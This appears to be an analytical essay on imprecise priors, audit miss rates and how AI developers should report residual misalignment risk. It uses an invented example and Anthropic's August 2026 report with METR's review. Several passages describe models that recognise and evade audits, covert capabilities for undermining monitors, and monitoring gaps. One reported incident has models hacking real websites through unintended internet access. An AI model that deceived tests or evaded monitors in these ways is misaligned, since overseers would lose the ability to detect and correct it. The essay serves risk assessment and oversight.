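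The worst-case rule goes beyond ordinary prudence. It gives a veto to any adviser who thinks the audit was as weak as its bounds allow and whose prior is above 1.3%, however many others disagree. It also adds caution to a calculation that already counts the harm from sabotage as a loss of 99. With the vacuous prior, belief inertia would make the developer hold back after any number of clean audits. The developer has to justify this much caution, though there may be good reasons for it, especially when the people who would suffer the harm had no say in the decision.

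The permissive rules avoid this kind of commitment but leave the decision open. Levi's full theory has a second stage, in which the decision-maker's values narrow the E-admissible options. A developer could use the worst case at that stage and hold back, or use the best case and deploy, so its attitude to ambiguity would still decide the outcome.

### The case for a single prior

A defender of ordinary expected value can reply that the developer doesn't need any of these rules. Suppose the developer thinks the advisers with priors of 0.1% and 30% are equally likely to be right. Before the audit, the expected value of deploying is 1 − 100p, so averaging it over the two advisers gives the same result as using their average prior of 15.05%. In a one-off choice with no chance to learn more, only the average prior matters.

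This remains true after an audit with known error rates, as long as the developer averages the priors before updating. An average prior of 15.05% gives an r of 5.3% after the central audit. Updating each adviser's prior first and then taking a simple average gives 6.0%, which is too high because it keeps the advisers' weights equal after the clean result. The adviser with the higher prior thought a clean result less likely, so that adviser's weight should fall from 50% to 44%.

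In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) makes a more ambitious argument for single probabilities. He asks the reader to imagine being offered two bets on a proposition H, one immediately after the other.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, learns nothing about H in between, and cares only about money. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga argues that refusing both is irrational. People with a single probability for H never have a reason to refuse both, because bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 60%, bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions.

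Now suppose the person's probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%. A permissive rule allows the person to refuse A because the probability of H might be 80%, and then to refuse B because it might be 10%. The person ends up with nothing, having passed up a guaranteed $5. A developer could be similarly inconsistent if it held a model back because misalignment might be common and then refused to pay for an investigation because misalignment might be rare.

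Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. One is for people to bet according to the midpoint of their range, which is 45% here. They would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and if the evidence can't justify a probability of exactly 45%, it would be odd for it to justify that exact price. Another is to say that refusing bet A narrows the person's range to 60% to 80%, which makes bet B attractive. Elga objects that refusing a bet on the weather doesn't give a person any evidence about the weather.

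The remaining suggestions make the second choice depend on the first. People might have to stick to a plan that rules out refusing both bets, or might have to judge the sequence of choices as a whole. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has already refused A, her possible gains and losses from B are the same as if nobody had ever offered her A. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B after refusing A but let her refuse B if she was never offered A.

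Single probabilities are also easier to score against outcomes. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem showing that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A developer that reports only ranges will therefore find it harder to build a measurable record of accuracy. *Imprecise Epistemic Values and Imprecise Credences* replies that arguments of this kind fail if imprecise beliefs are indeterminate, meaning there is no fact about which probability the person holds.

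### Replies to Elga

The most successful reply combines the worst-case rule with looking ahead. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) sets out the steps for someone whose range is 10% to 80%.

| After the first choice | Worst expected value of accepting B | Worst expected value of refusing B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted A | $5 | −$5 |
| Refused A | −$7.50 | $0 |

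The person can predict that they will accept B if they accept A, and refuse B if they refuse A. The first choice is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so the person accepts both bets. The argument about Sally can also be answered, because someone who uses the worst-case rule has a reason to treat B differently after accepting A, when it removes a risk instead of creating one.

Elga (2012), *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the worst-case rule escapes the original argument, but adds that the rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. This can happen in the dilation example, where everyone agrees on a 3% prior but nobody knows the miss rate. Suppose deploying a misaligned model has a payoff of −31 instead of −99, so that deploying without an audit is worth 1 − 32 × 0.03, or +0.04.

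Since r could be as high as 3.2% after a clean audit and 38% after an alarm, the worst-case value of deploying is negative either way, so the developer doesn't deploy and loses the 0.04. A developer that foresaw this would give up as much as 0.04 to avoid a free audit, which is awkward for a rule meant to encourage caution.

Chandler considers a slightly weaker version of Elga's requirement, which applies only to people who remember their first choice, know their own beliefs, and are certain that they will choose rationally and keep the same view of H. Chandler proves that such people never refuse both bets if they follow the worst-case rule, but may do so under E-admissibility or maximality. Elga's example is therefore a better argument against permissive rules than against imprecise probabilities.

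Mahtani is less satisfied with this defence. She argues that people with imprecise probabilities bet in unstable and unpredictable ways, whereas the defence assumes they can predict their own second choice. She thinks her stronger version of the argument may have an answer, but one with significant drawbacks.

Others deny that refusing both bets is always irrational. Levi accepted that his theory permits refusing both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bradley and Steele also defend rules that permit this, though they find the worst-case rule's consequences counterintuitive in other problems. They add that if Elga's argument worked, it would also show that any two goods can be ranked, which seems too strong.

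Sarah Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), compares these cases to moral dilemmas. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, recounts her example of someone who can't tell whether their mother would be happier living with them or with a sister in a distant city. One day they lean towards their own home and refuse to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 air miles. The next day they lean towards the sister's and refuse to trade 5,000 air miles for six bus tickets. Making both trades would have left them with one more ticket, but Moss thinks this is just an ordinary change of mind.

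Moss holds that people with imprecise probabilities "identify" with one precise probability whenever they act, and may identify with another later. Lennertz interprets this as accepting a probability for the purpose at hand, much as a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent without believing it. James Joyce, by contrast, wrote that people in this position need "some decision rule that will tell you how to make choices". Moss's view may suit private dilemmas, but it would let a developer hold a model back one day and deploy it the next on the same evidence. Outsiders couldn't distinguish that change of mind from a response to commercial pressure.

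The dispute continues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Elga's argument fails, both as a case against every imprecise decision rule and as a case against imprecise belief. It also reports that several newer decision theories, including Rinard's in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, may have trouble with a version of Ellsberg's choices.

In a forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Grilo (2026) endorses Elga's conclusion. A commenter replied that people can accept bet A just to avoid refusing both bets. Grilo objected that imprecise probabilities are supposed to leave people free to refuse A, and the commenter answered that they are free to refuse it only when it is offered alone. But someone who accepts A but not B can lose $10, so the commenter's strategy guarantees a gain only if the person will go on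 to accept B.

### The problem of choosing one prior

A developer persuaded by the single-prior side still has to choose the prior. With the central audit, the central prior of 3% gives an r of 0.97%, so deploying is just better than holding back. But the developer might instead spread its belief evenly over the logarithm of the prior, so that each doubling within the interval from 0.1% to 30% gets equal weight. This is called a log-uniform distribution, and it is a common way to express uncertainty about an order of magnitude. Its average is

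(0.30 − 0.001) / ln(0.30/0.001) = 0.299/5.70 = 5.2%

That prior gives an r of 1.7%, and the developer should hold back. Other apparently reasonable choices spread the answers further.

| How the invented developer chooses one prior | Prior | r | Value of deploying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the log-uniform distribution | 1.7% | 0.55% | +0.45 | Deploy |
| Central estimate | 3% | 0.97% | +0.03 | Deploy |
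| Average of the log-uniform distribution | 5.2% | 1.7% | −0.72 | Hold back |
| Average of three advisers (0.1%, 3%, 30%) | 11% | 3.8% | −2.8 | Hold back |
| Average of an even spread from 0.1% to 30% | 15% | 5.3% | −4.3 | Hold back |

The averages are high because they depend mostly on the top of the interval. In the log-uniform distribution, priors above 10% have 19% of the weight but account for two thirds of the average. If the upper endpoint were below about 16% instead of 30%, the average would favour deploying. A developer who averages therefore still has to defend the highest prior.

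A defender of single priors can answer that these are different beliefs and so naturally lead to different decisions. Someone who really has the log-uniform belief should hold back, and someone whose considered prior is 3% should deploy. The table shows only that a developer with no settled belief can't get one from a neutral formula. Imprecise priors have a similar weakness, because somebody has to choose the endpoints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that doubts about the exact set could lead to a set of sets, and so on without end, and it treats where to stop as a practical matter.

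A developer can act on one prior and still publish the whole range, so readers can see how much the decision depends on that prior.

### Are imprecise priors motivated at all?

Critics in forum discussions see no need for imprecise priors. They argue that supporters have not demonstrated their strong claim that no single prior represents a person's knowledge. Someone who doesn't know a coin's bias, for example, can use a probability distribution over the possible biases. Each toss then changes what they expect from later ones, so a single prior can represent their ignorance of the bias.

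Defenders of imprecise priors respond by asking critics for a prior on a harder question, such as whether a superintelligence a thousand years from now will have values close to those of people alive today. They also ask for a reason to prefer that number to nearby ones. The critics could arrive at a number by considering how they would bet, but the defenders reply that a bet is a decision based on beliefs, not a belief itself. The two sides ended up disagreeing about which of them has the burden of proof.

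*shady gambles* (2008), a blog post, uses only a single prior to explain why it seems sensible to refuse bets on unfamiliar matters. Someone who offers such a bet may know more about the matter, so the offer itself is a reason for suspicion. In an audit, the better-informed party might be a model that hides its goals, but the miss rate already accounts for that.

A set of priors can still record a disagreement between advisers, because Elga's position allows different people to have different probabilities on the same evidence, as long as each person's probability is precise.

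### Do averages mislead?

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund essay contest, argues that "means are misleading" when estimates span orders of magnitude. It breaks AI catastrophe into six steps that must all happen. In a survey of 42 people, the average probabilities for these steps multiply to 18.7%, but the essay's best estimate is about 1.6%. It concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. These figures illustrate the argument but are too old to represent current opinion.

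The argument relies on how probabilities multiply. Suppose a catastrophe needs two independent steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The risk is below 10% in three of the four cases because one unlikely step is enough to make the whole sequence unlikely. The average is still 25%, which is the product of the two average probabilities of 50%. The essay is right that the typical case can be far below the average, but that doesn't make the average wrong.

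Commenters on the essay objected that the different probabilities should be combined into one before a decision. A defence of the essay compares the problem to buying a house in an area where a bad electrician wired some of the homes. A house he wired has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and any other house has a 1% chance. If he wired 18% of the houses, the average risk is about 10%. But no house has a 10% risk, and an owner who learned that he had wired their house would act very differently from one who learned that he hadn't.

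Both sides are partly right, because they have different decisions in mind. An owner who must decide today whether to buy one year's insurance, and can't investigate, needs only the average. Over five years, the spread also matters. An independent 10% risk each year gives a 41% chance of at least one fire, but the mixture of good and bad wiring gives only 21%, because the fires are concentrated in a few houses.

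In the invented example, the log-uniform distribution puts 60% of its weight on priors for which deploying is better after the central audit. A developer that followed this majority would deploy, and its model would probably be sound, but deploying would still be a bad bet because its average value is −0.72. If the developer can investigate first, the spread of priors is a reason to look for evidence that separates low priors from high ones, such as how often similar training has produced severe misalignment. If it has to decide now and is willing to put weights on the priors, it should use the average value.

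## Writing the report, with Anthropic's August 2026 report as the example

A developer that has calculated a range for the residual misalignment probability, r, must decide how to publish it. AI developers have mostly used words such as "very low". They could instead publish a numerical range with its inputs, a table of results for different priors, the likelihood ratio L alone, or a pair of figures called belief and plausibility. Anthropic's August 2026 report is a useful test of these formats because it presents its argument claim by claim and outsiders have reviewed it.

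### Words and ranges

A verbal rating is quick to read and can reflect evidence that nobody knows how to quantify. But readers attach different numbers to the same words. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested this in 24 countries with phrases from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. Readers generally took its phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the panel's definitions.

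A defined phrase can still be too broad for a decision. If the invented developer used the panel's scale, "very unlikely" would mean anything from 0 to 10%, so the phrase would not show whether the risk was below the developer's deployment threshold of 1%.

A developer may fear that publishing a range as wide as 0.01% to 25% will reduce the public's trust in it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, that tested how people respond to uncertainty about facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming. People noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range lowered their trust in the number and its source only slightly. Most of the loss of trust came from verbal statements of uncertainty. The ranges in these experiments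 were far narrower than 0.01% to 25%, so the result is only mildly reassuring for an AI developer.

Readers also guess which values within a range are most likely. In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory found that these guesses varied widely, and that adding a best estimate made people more likely to imagine a bell-shaped curve around it. In *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017), Dieckmann and colleagues reported that ranges can encourage motivated reasoning, because readers can treat the values that suit them as the most likely.

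This is awkward for a set of priors, which doesn't make any value more likely than another. A reader who sees "0.97% (0.01% to 25%)" may well assume that 25% is a remote possibility, but an adviser with a 30% prior should conclude 25% if the audit was weak. The developer can reduce the confusion by stating who or what each end of the range comes from.

### Formats that leave the prior to the reader

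Clinical trials have a similar problem, because doctors disagree beforehand about whether a treatment works. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) recommended analysing the same data with several priors. Under a sceptical prior a large benefit is improbable, and under an enthusiastic prior it is expected. There is good reason to stop a trial and adopt the treatment if the results would convince a sceptic, and to stop and abandon it if they would disappoint an enthusiast.

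Before deployment, an audit has to convince the person most worried about misalignment. Calling this person the "sceptic" can mislead, because someone sceptical of AI risk starts with a low prior and needs the least convincing. In the invented example, a table with a row for each prior shows that the most worried adviser's r is between 4.1% and 25% after the audit, still above the 1% threshold.

Forensic scientists often leave out the prior. An expert who compares DNA samples may report only how much more probable the match is if the suspect left the sample than if somebody else did. The court then combines this likelihood ratio with the rest of the evidence. An auditor could similarly report that a clean result multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.10 to 0.78, and leave the starting odds to the reader. This especially suits outside auditors, who may know their own tests better than how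 the developer trained the model.

But some readers will confuse the strength of the evidence with the conclusion. The "prosecutor's fallacy" is to mistake the chance that an innocent suspect would match the evidence for the chance that a suspect who matches is innocent. A reader of an audit could similarly mistake a miss rate of 30% for a 30% chance that the model is misaligned. With a prior of 3%, the chance is actually 0.97%.

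The likelihood ratio also involves judgement. Lund and Iyer (2017), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, objected in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* that an expert's ratio depends on the expert's modelling choices, so a court shouldn't simply adopt it. They wanted experts to show how much the ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions. Showing this matters even more for an audit than for a DNA test, because an audit's ratio depends on guesses about how many misaligned models would recognise that they were being tested.

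### Belief and plausibility

In the CSET brief of May 2026, Lohn turns an expert's evidence for an event (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I) into two figures that a developer could publish. For the triplet [C, N, I],

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I, or 1 − N

probability = C/(C + N)

The last formula leaves out ignorance, so people with the same Belief can give very different probabilities. Lohn illustrates this with the forecasts of 0.001 and 0.25 from the skeptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. The skeptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which gives 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001. The concerned group's might be [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which gives 0.0005/0.002 = 0.25.

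Both groups would then have a Belief of 0.05%, while Plausibility would be 50.05% for the skeptics and 99.85% for the concerned group. They would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ. Still, a developer whose advisers disagree by a factor of 300 could usefully ask whether they disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, or both.

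Lohn's warning that Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on a probability matters when experts conflict. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and 85% certain there won't be one, and another is 20% and 80% certain. Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine independent experts, multiplies the parts on which they agree and rescales:

for: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

against: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

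combined Belief = 0.03/(0.03 + 0.68) = 4.2%

Neither triplet includes any ignorance, so Plausibility is also 4.2% and the range is a single number, lower than either expert's estimate. That makes sense if each expert has separate evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. If both had read the same articles, Lohn would use logarithmic pooling, which is closer to averaging and gives about 17% here. Yager's rule treats the experts' conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls the potential for such varied results an important shortcoming of the rules.

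Converting a triplet back into one probability is also misleading. The invented example's priors, from 0.1% to 30%, correspond to the triplet [0.001, 0.70, 0.299]. The formula converts this to 0.14%, far below the central prior of 3%, because it discards the 0.299 assigned to ignorance, which is the width of the range.

| Format | The invented result in this format | Main advantage | Main drawback |
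|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal rating | "Low", for example | Quick to read | Readers can't check or update it |
| Range with inputs | 0.01% to 25%, with the ranges for p, m and f | Shows what the result depends on | Readers may imagine a bell curve |
| Table of priors | 0.01% to 0.08% for the lowest prior, 4.1% to 25% for the highest | Readers can find their own row | Takes more space |
| Likelihood ratio | Odds multiplied by 0.10 to 0.78 | Needs no agreed prior | Easy to mistake for r |
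| Belief and plausibility | Before the audit, 0.1% and 30% | Separates ignorance from evidence against | Depends on the combination rule |

The formats can be combined. A range with its inputs and a short table of priors provides most of what the other formats offer, and a verbal rating does little harm if the numbers appear beside it.

### From "very low" to "low"

Since 2025, Anthropic has rated risk in words. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues described the risk from the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company kept "very low" in February and April 2026, although it reported a higher risk in April. In August, it changed the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, under a headline about Anthropic seeing AI risks rise.

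According to Mowshowitz, in the overall assessment in section 2.19 of the August report, Anthropic cites the same incidents but thinks its arguments "likely still support" the old rating of "very low", and chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. In April, Anthropic had kept the rating the same even though it thought the risk had risen. Someone following only the ratings would have missed that rise and might have overlooked the role of uncertainty in the August change.

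Mowshowitz also doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and would lean towards "medium". Without definitions, readers can't easily tell whether Mowshowitz and Anthropic disagree about the risk or about what the words mean.

Adding up the risks as numbers would have exposed another problem that is easy to overlook when they are described in words. The report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that somebody inserts in training, as "low". Mowshowitz points out that this alone rules out an overall rating of "very low", since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

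### The August argument as a prior and an audit

Anthropic divides naturally arising misalignment into three kinds. Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs and "context-dependent" if it occurs only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The company then considers how likely each kind is, what harm it could do, and what safeguards apply.

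| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm | Chance that safeguards prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Likely, by definition | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate claim | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

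Claim 3 is the closest match to a prior and an audit. Claim 3.1 is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models. Claim 3.2 is that it is only "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and Claim 3.3 gives the same grade based on the training that the models actually received. An analyst could assess these three claims without seeing the audit of the new models, so together they act as the prior, p. Claim 3.4 is that this misalignment is "unlikely" given the alignment assessment, which is the audit. The conclusion, "very unlikely", corresponds to r.

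The match isn't exact, because Claim 3.4 is about how likely the conclusion is rather than how strong the evidence is. A reader can't tell whether "unlikely" is based on the assessment alone or also on the reasons in the first three parts. If it already includes those reasons, combining it with them would count them twice. The method would replace Claim 3.4 with a miss rate, m, and a false-alarm rate, f. For example, the company could estimate m as how often its assessment would come out clean for a model with severe pervasive misalignment.

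Anthropic argues in Claim 3.4 that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines the assessment. Mowshowitz replies that this awareness undermines the assessment much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The miss rate concerns only misaligned models, so evidence that awareness makes little difference in apparently sound models doesn't settle the dispute. Mowshowitz also worries that a company that knows what its assessment measures will tend to train models to do well on it. Claude's review of the risk assessment, which Anthropic included in the report, raised the same concern.

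The miss rate is also low almost by definition if "pervasive" misalignment means misalignment broad enough that the company would expect testing to reveal it. Mowshowitz notes that the "context" in context-dependent misalignment could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Such a model belongs in the table's last row, where Anthropic has less confidence and makes no separate claim about probability. A numerical version of the report would need a separate range for each row, and the last row's range would probably be the widest.

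### When one claim supports the others

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs that monitors would catch. It supports several cells in the table, though it doesn't fill any of them itself. If the models could hide their intentions well, the lack of warning signs in earlier models would be less reassuring, the audit would miss more, and safeguards would stop less of the harm. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

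The errors in these claims are therefore linked, and an analyst who treats them as independent will underestimate the risk. Suppose, in the invented example, that there is a 10% chance the model has strong covert capabilities. The figures below are also invented, apart from the ranges already in use.

| Input in the invented example | Without covert capabilities | With covert capabilities | Average |
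|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 10% | – |
| Prior, p | 3% | 30% | 5.7% |
| Miss rate, m | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| Share of harm that safeguards fail to stop | 10% | 80% | 17% |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the averages in the last column give an r of 2.1%. Multiplying by the 17% of harm that gets past the safeguards gives 0.36%. Keeping the inputs linked gives

misaligned and clean: 0.9 × 0.03 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.0291

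sound and clean: 0.95 × (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.70) = 0.896

r = 0.0291/(0.0291 + 0.896) = 3.1%

Nearly three quarters of that 3.1% comes from the case with covert capabilities, where the safeguards are weakest. The product of r and the unstopped harm is now 1.9%, about five times the figure from the averages. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Claim 6 without the arithmetic: if pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to detect it, so its safeguards are less likely to stop the harm than its general record would suggest.

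A report can show the link by giving two sets of results, one assuming the central claim is true and one assuming it is false. In this example, r is 0.97% without covert capabilities and 24% with them. Readers who doubt Claim 1 can then see how their doubt affects r.

### Which parts have numbers

Anthropic grades all eight claims, and the four parts of Claim 3, in words. An outsider would have to invent a number to turn "somewhat unlikely" into a prior, so any range for r they calculated from these grades would mostly reflect the numbers they chose.

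The report does have numbers about safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's summary of how the company monitors internal use, one automated monitor covers a quarter of the prompts and responses from the most common coding-agent software in which a model might take an impactful action. Researchers manually review about 50 of the most concerning records a week. A second filtering stage reduces false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two evaluations it also discarded most of the true positives.

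These figures are evidence about the share of harm that safeguards would fail to stop, and they're more useful to a critic than any of the grades. A reader can ask, for example, whether discarding most true positives matters if a misaligned model would misbehave many times. But the figures describe monitoring during use, not the audit before it, so they can't supply a value of m for Claim 3.4.

Anthropic's auditing games could supply a rough estimate of m, though the samples are small and the flaws were planted. The prior is harder to estimate, but the company could publish the lowest and highest priors held by its researchers and outside critics, without endorsing either.

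### What METR found

Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's reports from the start. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of the first report, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the company's assessment. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but largely because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training played a smaller part. Of the three factors, they relied mostly on how little harm a misaligned model could do, rather than on a low r or good monitoring.

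That makes the agreement more fragile than the shared rating suggests. Suppose a more capable model passes the same audit under the same safeguards. Someone who relied on alignment training could keep the rating, while someone who relied on limited capabilities would have to raise it. Readers could anticipate this disagreement if the report gave each factor separately.

Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence about misalignment itself. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. If a company's process would conclude "low" whether the risk was low or high, the conclusion provides little evidence, just like an audit with a likelihood ratio near 1.

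Some of the reviewers' concerns came from examples in the internal version that the public can't see. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied, so a reader of the public version would tend to underestimate the share of harm that gets past the safeguards. Redaction is sometimes necessary, but the company could at least state whether the withheld evidence would change either end of a range, and ask the reviewers to confirm this.

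METR describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or vetoed its publication, but Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication review.

METR's reviews of a different threat, that AI could dangerously speed up AI research, show what a number adds. In May, METR (2026) did not think the February report adequately supported its rating of "very low" for this threat. By November, METR had much more access, including extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

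Anthropic defines that threshold as AI doubling the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. The company thought its models hadn't reached it. The two organisations agreed on the word but may have disagreed about the number, and having a number made it clear what any disagreement was about.

Cotra thinks the industry's current talk of verifying and auditing safety claims is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. No audit result would outright contradict "very unlikely", for example. If a company instead claimed that its audit misses at most 30% of a certain kind of misaligned model, an outside team could train ten such models and count how many passed. Seven passes would be strong evidence against the claim, since an audit with a 30% miss rate would pass seven or more only about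 1% of the time.

Cotra also considers it hard to bound risk confidently even over a few months, so more structured claims won't remove the uncertainty. The prior in particular can't be tested by auditing one more model. Outside reviewers could make the most progress on the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the performance of monitors, which are all testable.

### Separating a rise in risk from a rise in uncertainty

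The change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the models are more likely to cause harm than the company had thought, or that the company knows less than it had thought. Reporting a range lets readers tell which, as long as the company calculates it the same way each time.

If new evidence triples everyone's odds of misalignment in the invented example, both ends of the range and the central estimate rise. Suppose instead that the evidence doesn't change the central estimate but makes the developer less sure of its inputs, so that the lowest odds fall to a third of their previous value and the highest triple.

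| Invented example | Lowest r | Central r | Highest r | Highest odds divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 0.01% | 0.97% | 25% | 3,330 |
| Risk rises | 0.03% | 2.8% | 50% | 3,330 |
| Uncertainty rises | 0.003% | 0.97% | 50% | 30,000 |

The highest value is 50% in both new rows, so a developer would hide the difference between them by publishing only its worst case or by describing both as "low". With a deployment threshold of 1%, the central estimate favours holding back in the second row but still narrowly favours deploying in the third. The developer should respond to a rise in risk by changing the model or its safeguards, and to a rise in uncertainty by gathering better evidence.

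Evidence often bears on more than one input. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review after events at OpenAI. The models' behaviour is a reason to raise the prior for some kinds of misalignment, and the delay in noticing it is a reason to raise the upper limits on the miss rate and on the share of harm that monitoring fails to stop. A developer that published its inputs could show how much it had changed each one.

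Uncertainty can also rise without any incident. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements in capability. When a test stops distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones, the range should widen even if the central estimate stays the same.

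A rating can also change because the earlier one was wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company ran those chats without the filters for eleven months. In its August report, Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating for biological risk from "very low" to "low". If the earlier report had listed its inputs, the company could have corrected the one about filters and recalculated the rating.

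To make such changes visible, each new report should repeat the previous range, then show the effect of each changed input one at a time, much as a tornado chart does. If the developer also changes the set of priors or the definition of misalignment, it should recalculate the old range using the new set or definition, so that readers don't mistake a change of method for a change in the model.

### A model statement for the invented example

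The statement below uses the inputs of the invented example throughout. The advisers, annex and outside reviewer are invented too.

> The developer audited this version of its model for a persistent goal of sabotaging the developer's work. The auditors found no evidence of such a goal, and the model sabotaged none of 1,000 test tasks. Before the audit, three named advisers put the probability of such a goal at 0.1%, 3% and 30%. The annex gives their reasons, dated before testing began. The developer estimates that the audit would miss 10% to 70% of models with such a goal. The 70% is the 95% limit from a trial in which the auditors found all three planted saboteurs, and the 10% is a judgement. The developer also judges that the audit would wrongly flag at most 10% of models without such a goal, because auditors must reproduce severe behaviour before reporting it. After the clean audit, the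 probability is between 0.01% and 25%. Most of this range comes from the advisers' disagreement, and values near the middle are not necessarily more likely than values near the ends. Readers can look up their own prior in the table.

| Probability before the audit | After, if the audit is strong (L = 0.10) | After, central estimate (L = 0.32) | After, if the audit is weak (L = 0.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
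| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.32% | 0.78% |
| 3% | 0.31% | 0.97% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| 30% | 4.1% | 11.9% | 25% |

> If the model can recognise and deceive almost any test, the audit is weaker than the table assumes, and the highest figure could reach 30%. The developer estimates that deploying a model with such a goal would lose 99 times what deploying a sound one would gain, so it should deploy only if the probability is below 1%. Readers who put the probability below 1.3% before the audit should favour deploying, and those who put it above 9.2% should favour holding back. The answer for readers between those figures depends on the quality of the audit. The developer chose before the audit to minimise its largest possible regret, and under that rule it is holding the model back. It will reconsider if new evidence brings the highest figure below about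 2%. An outside reviewer has seen the evidence withheld from this statement and agrees that it would not move either end of the range.
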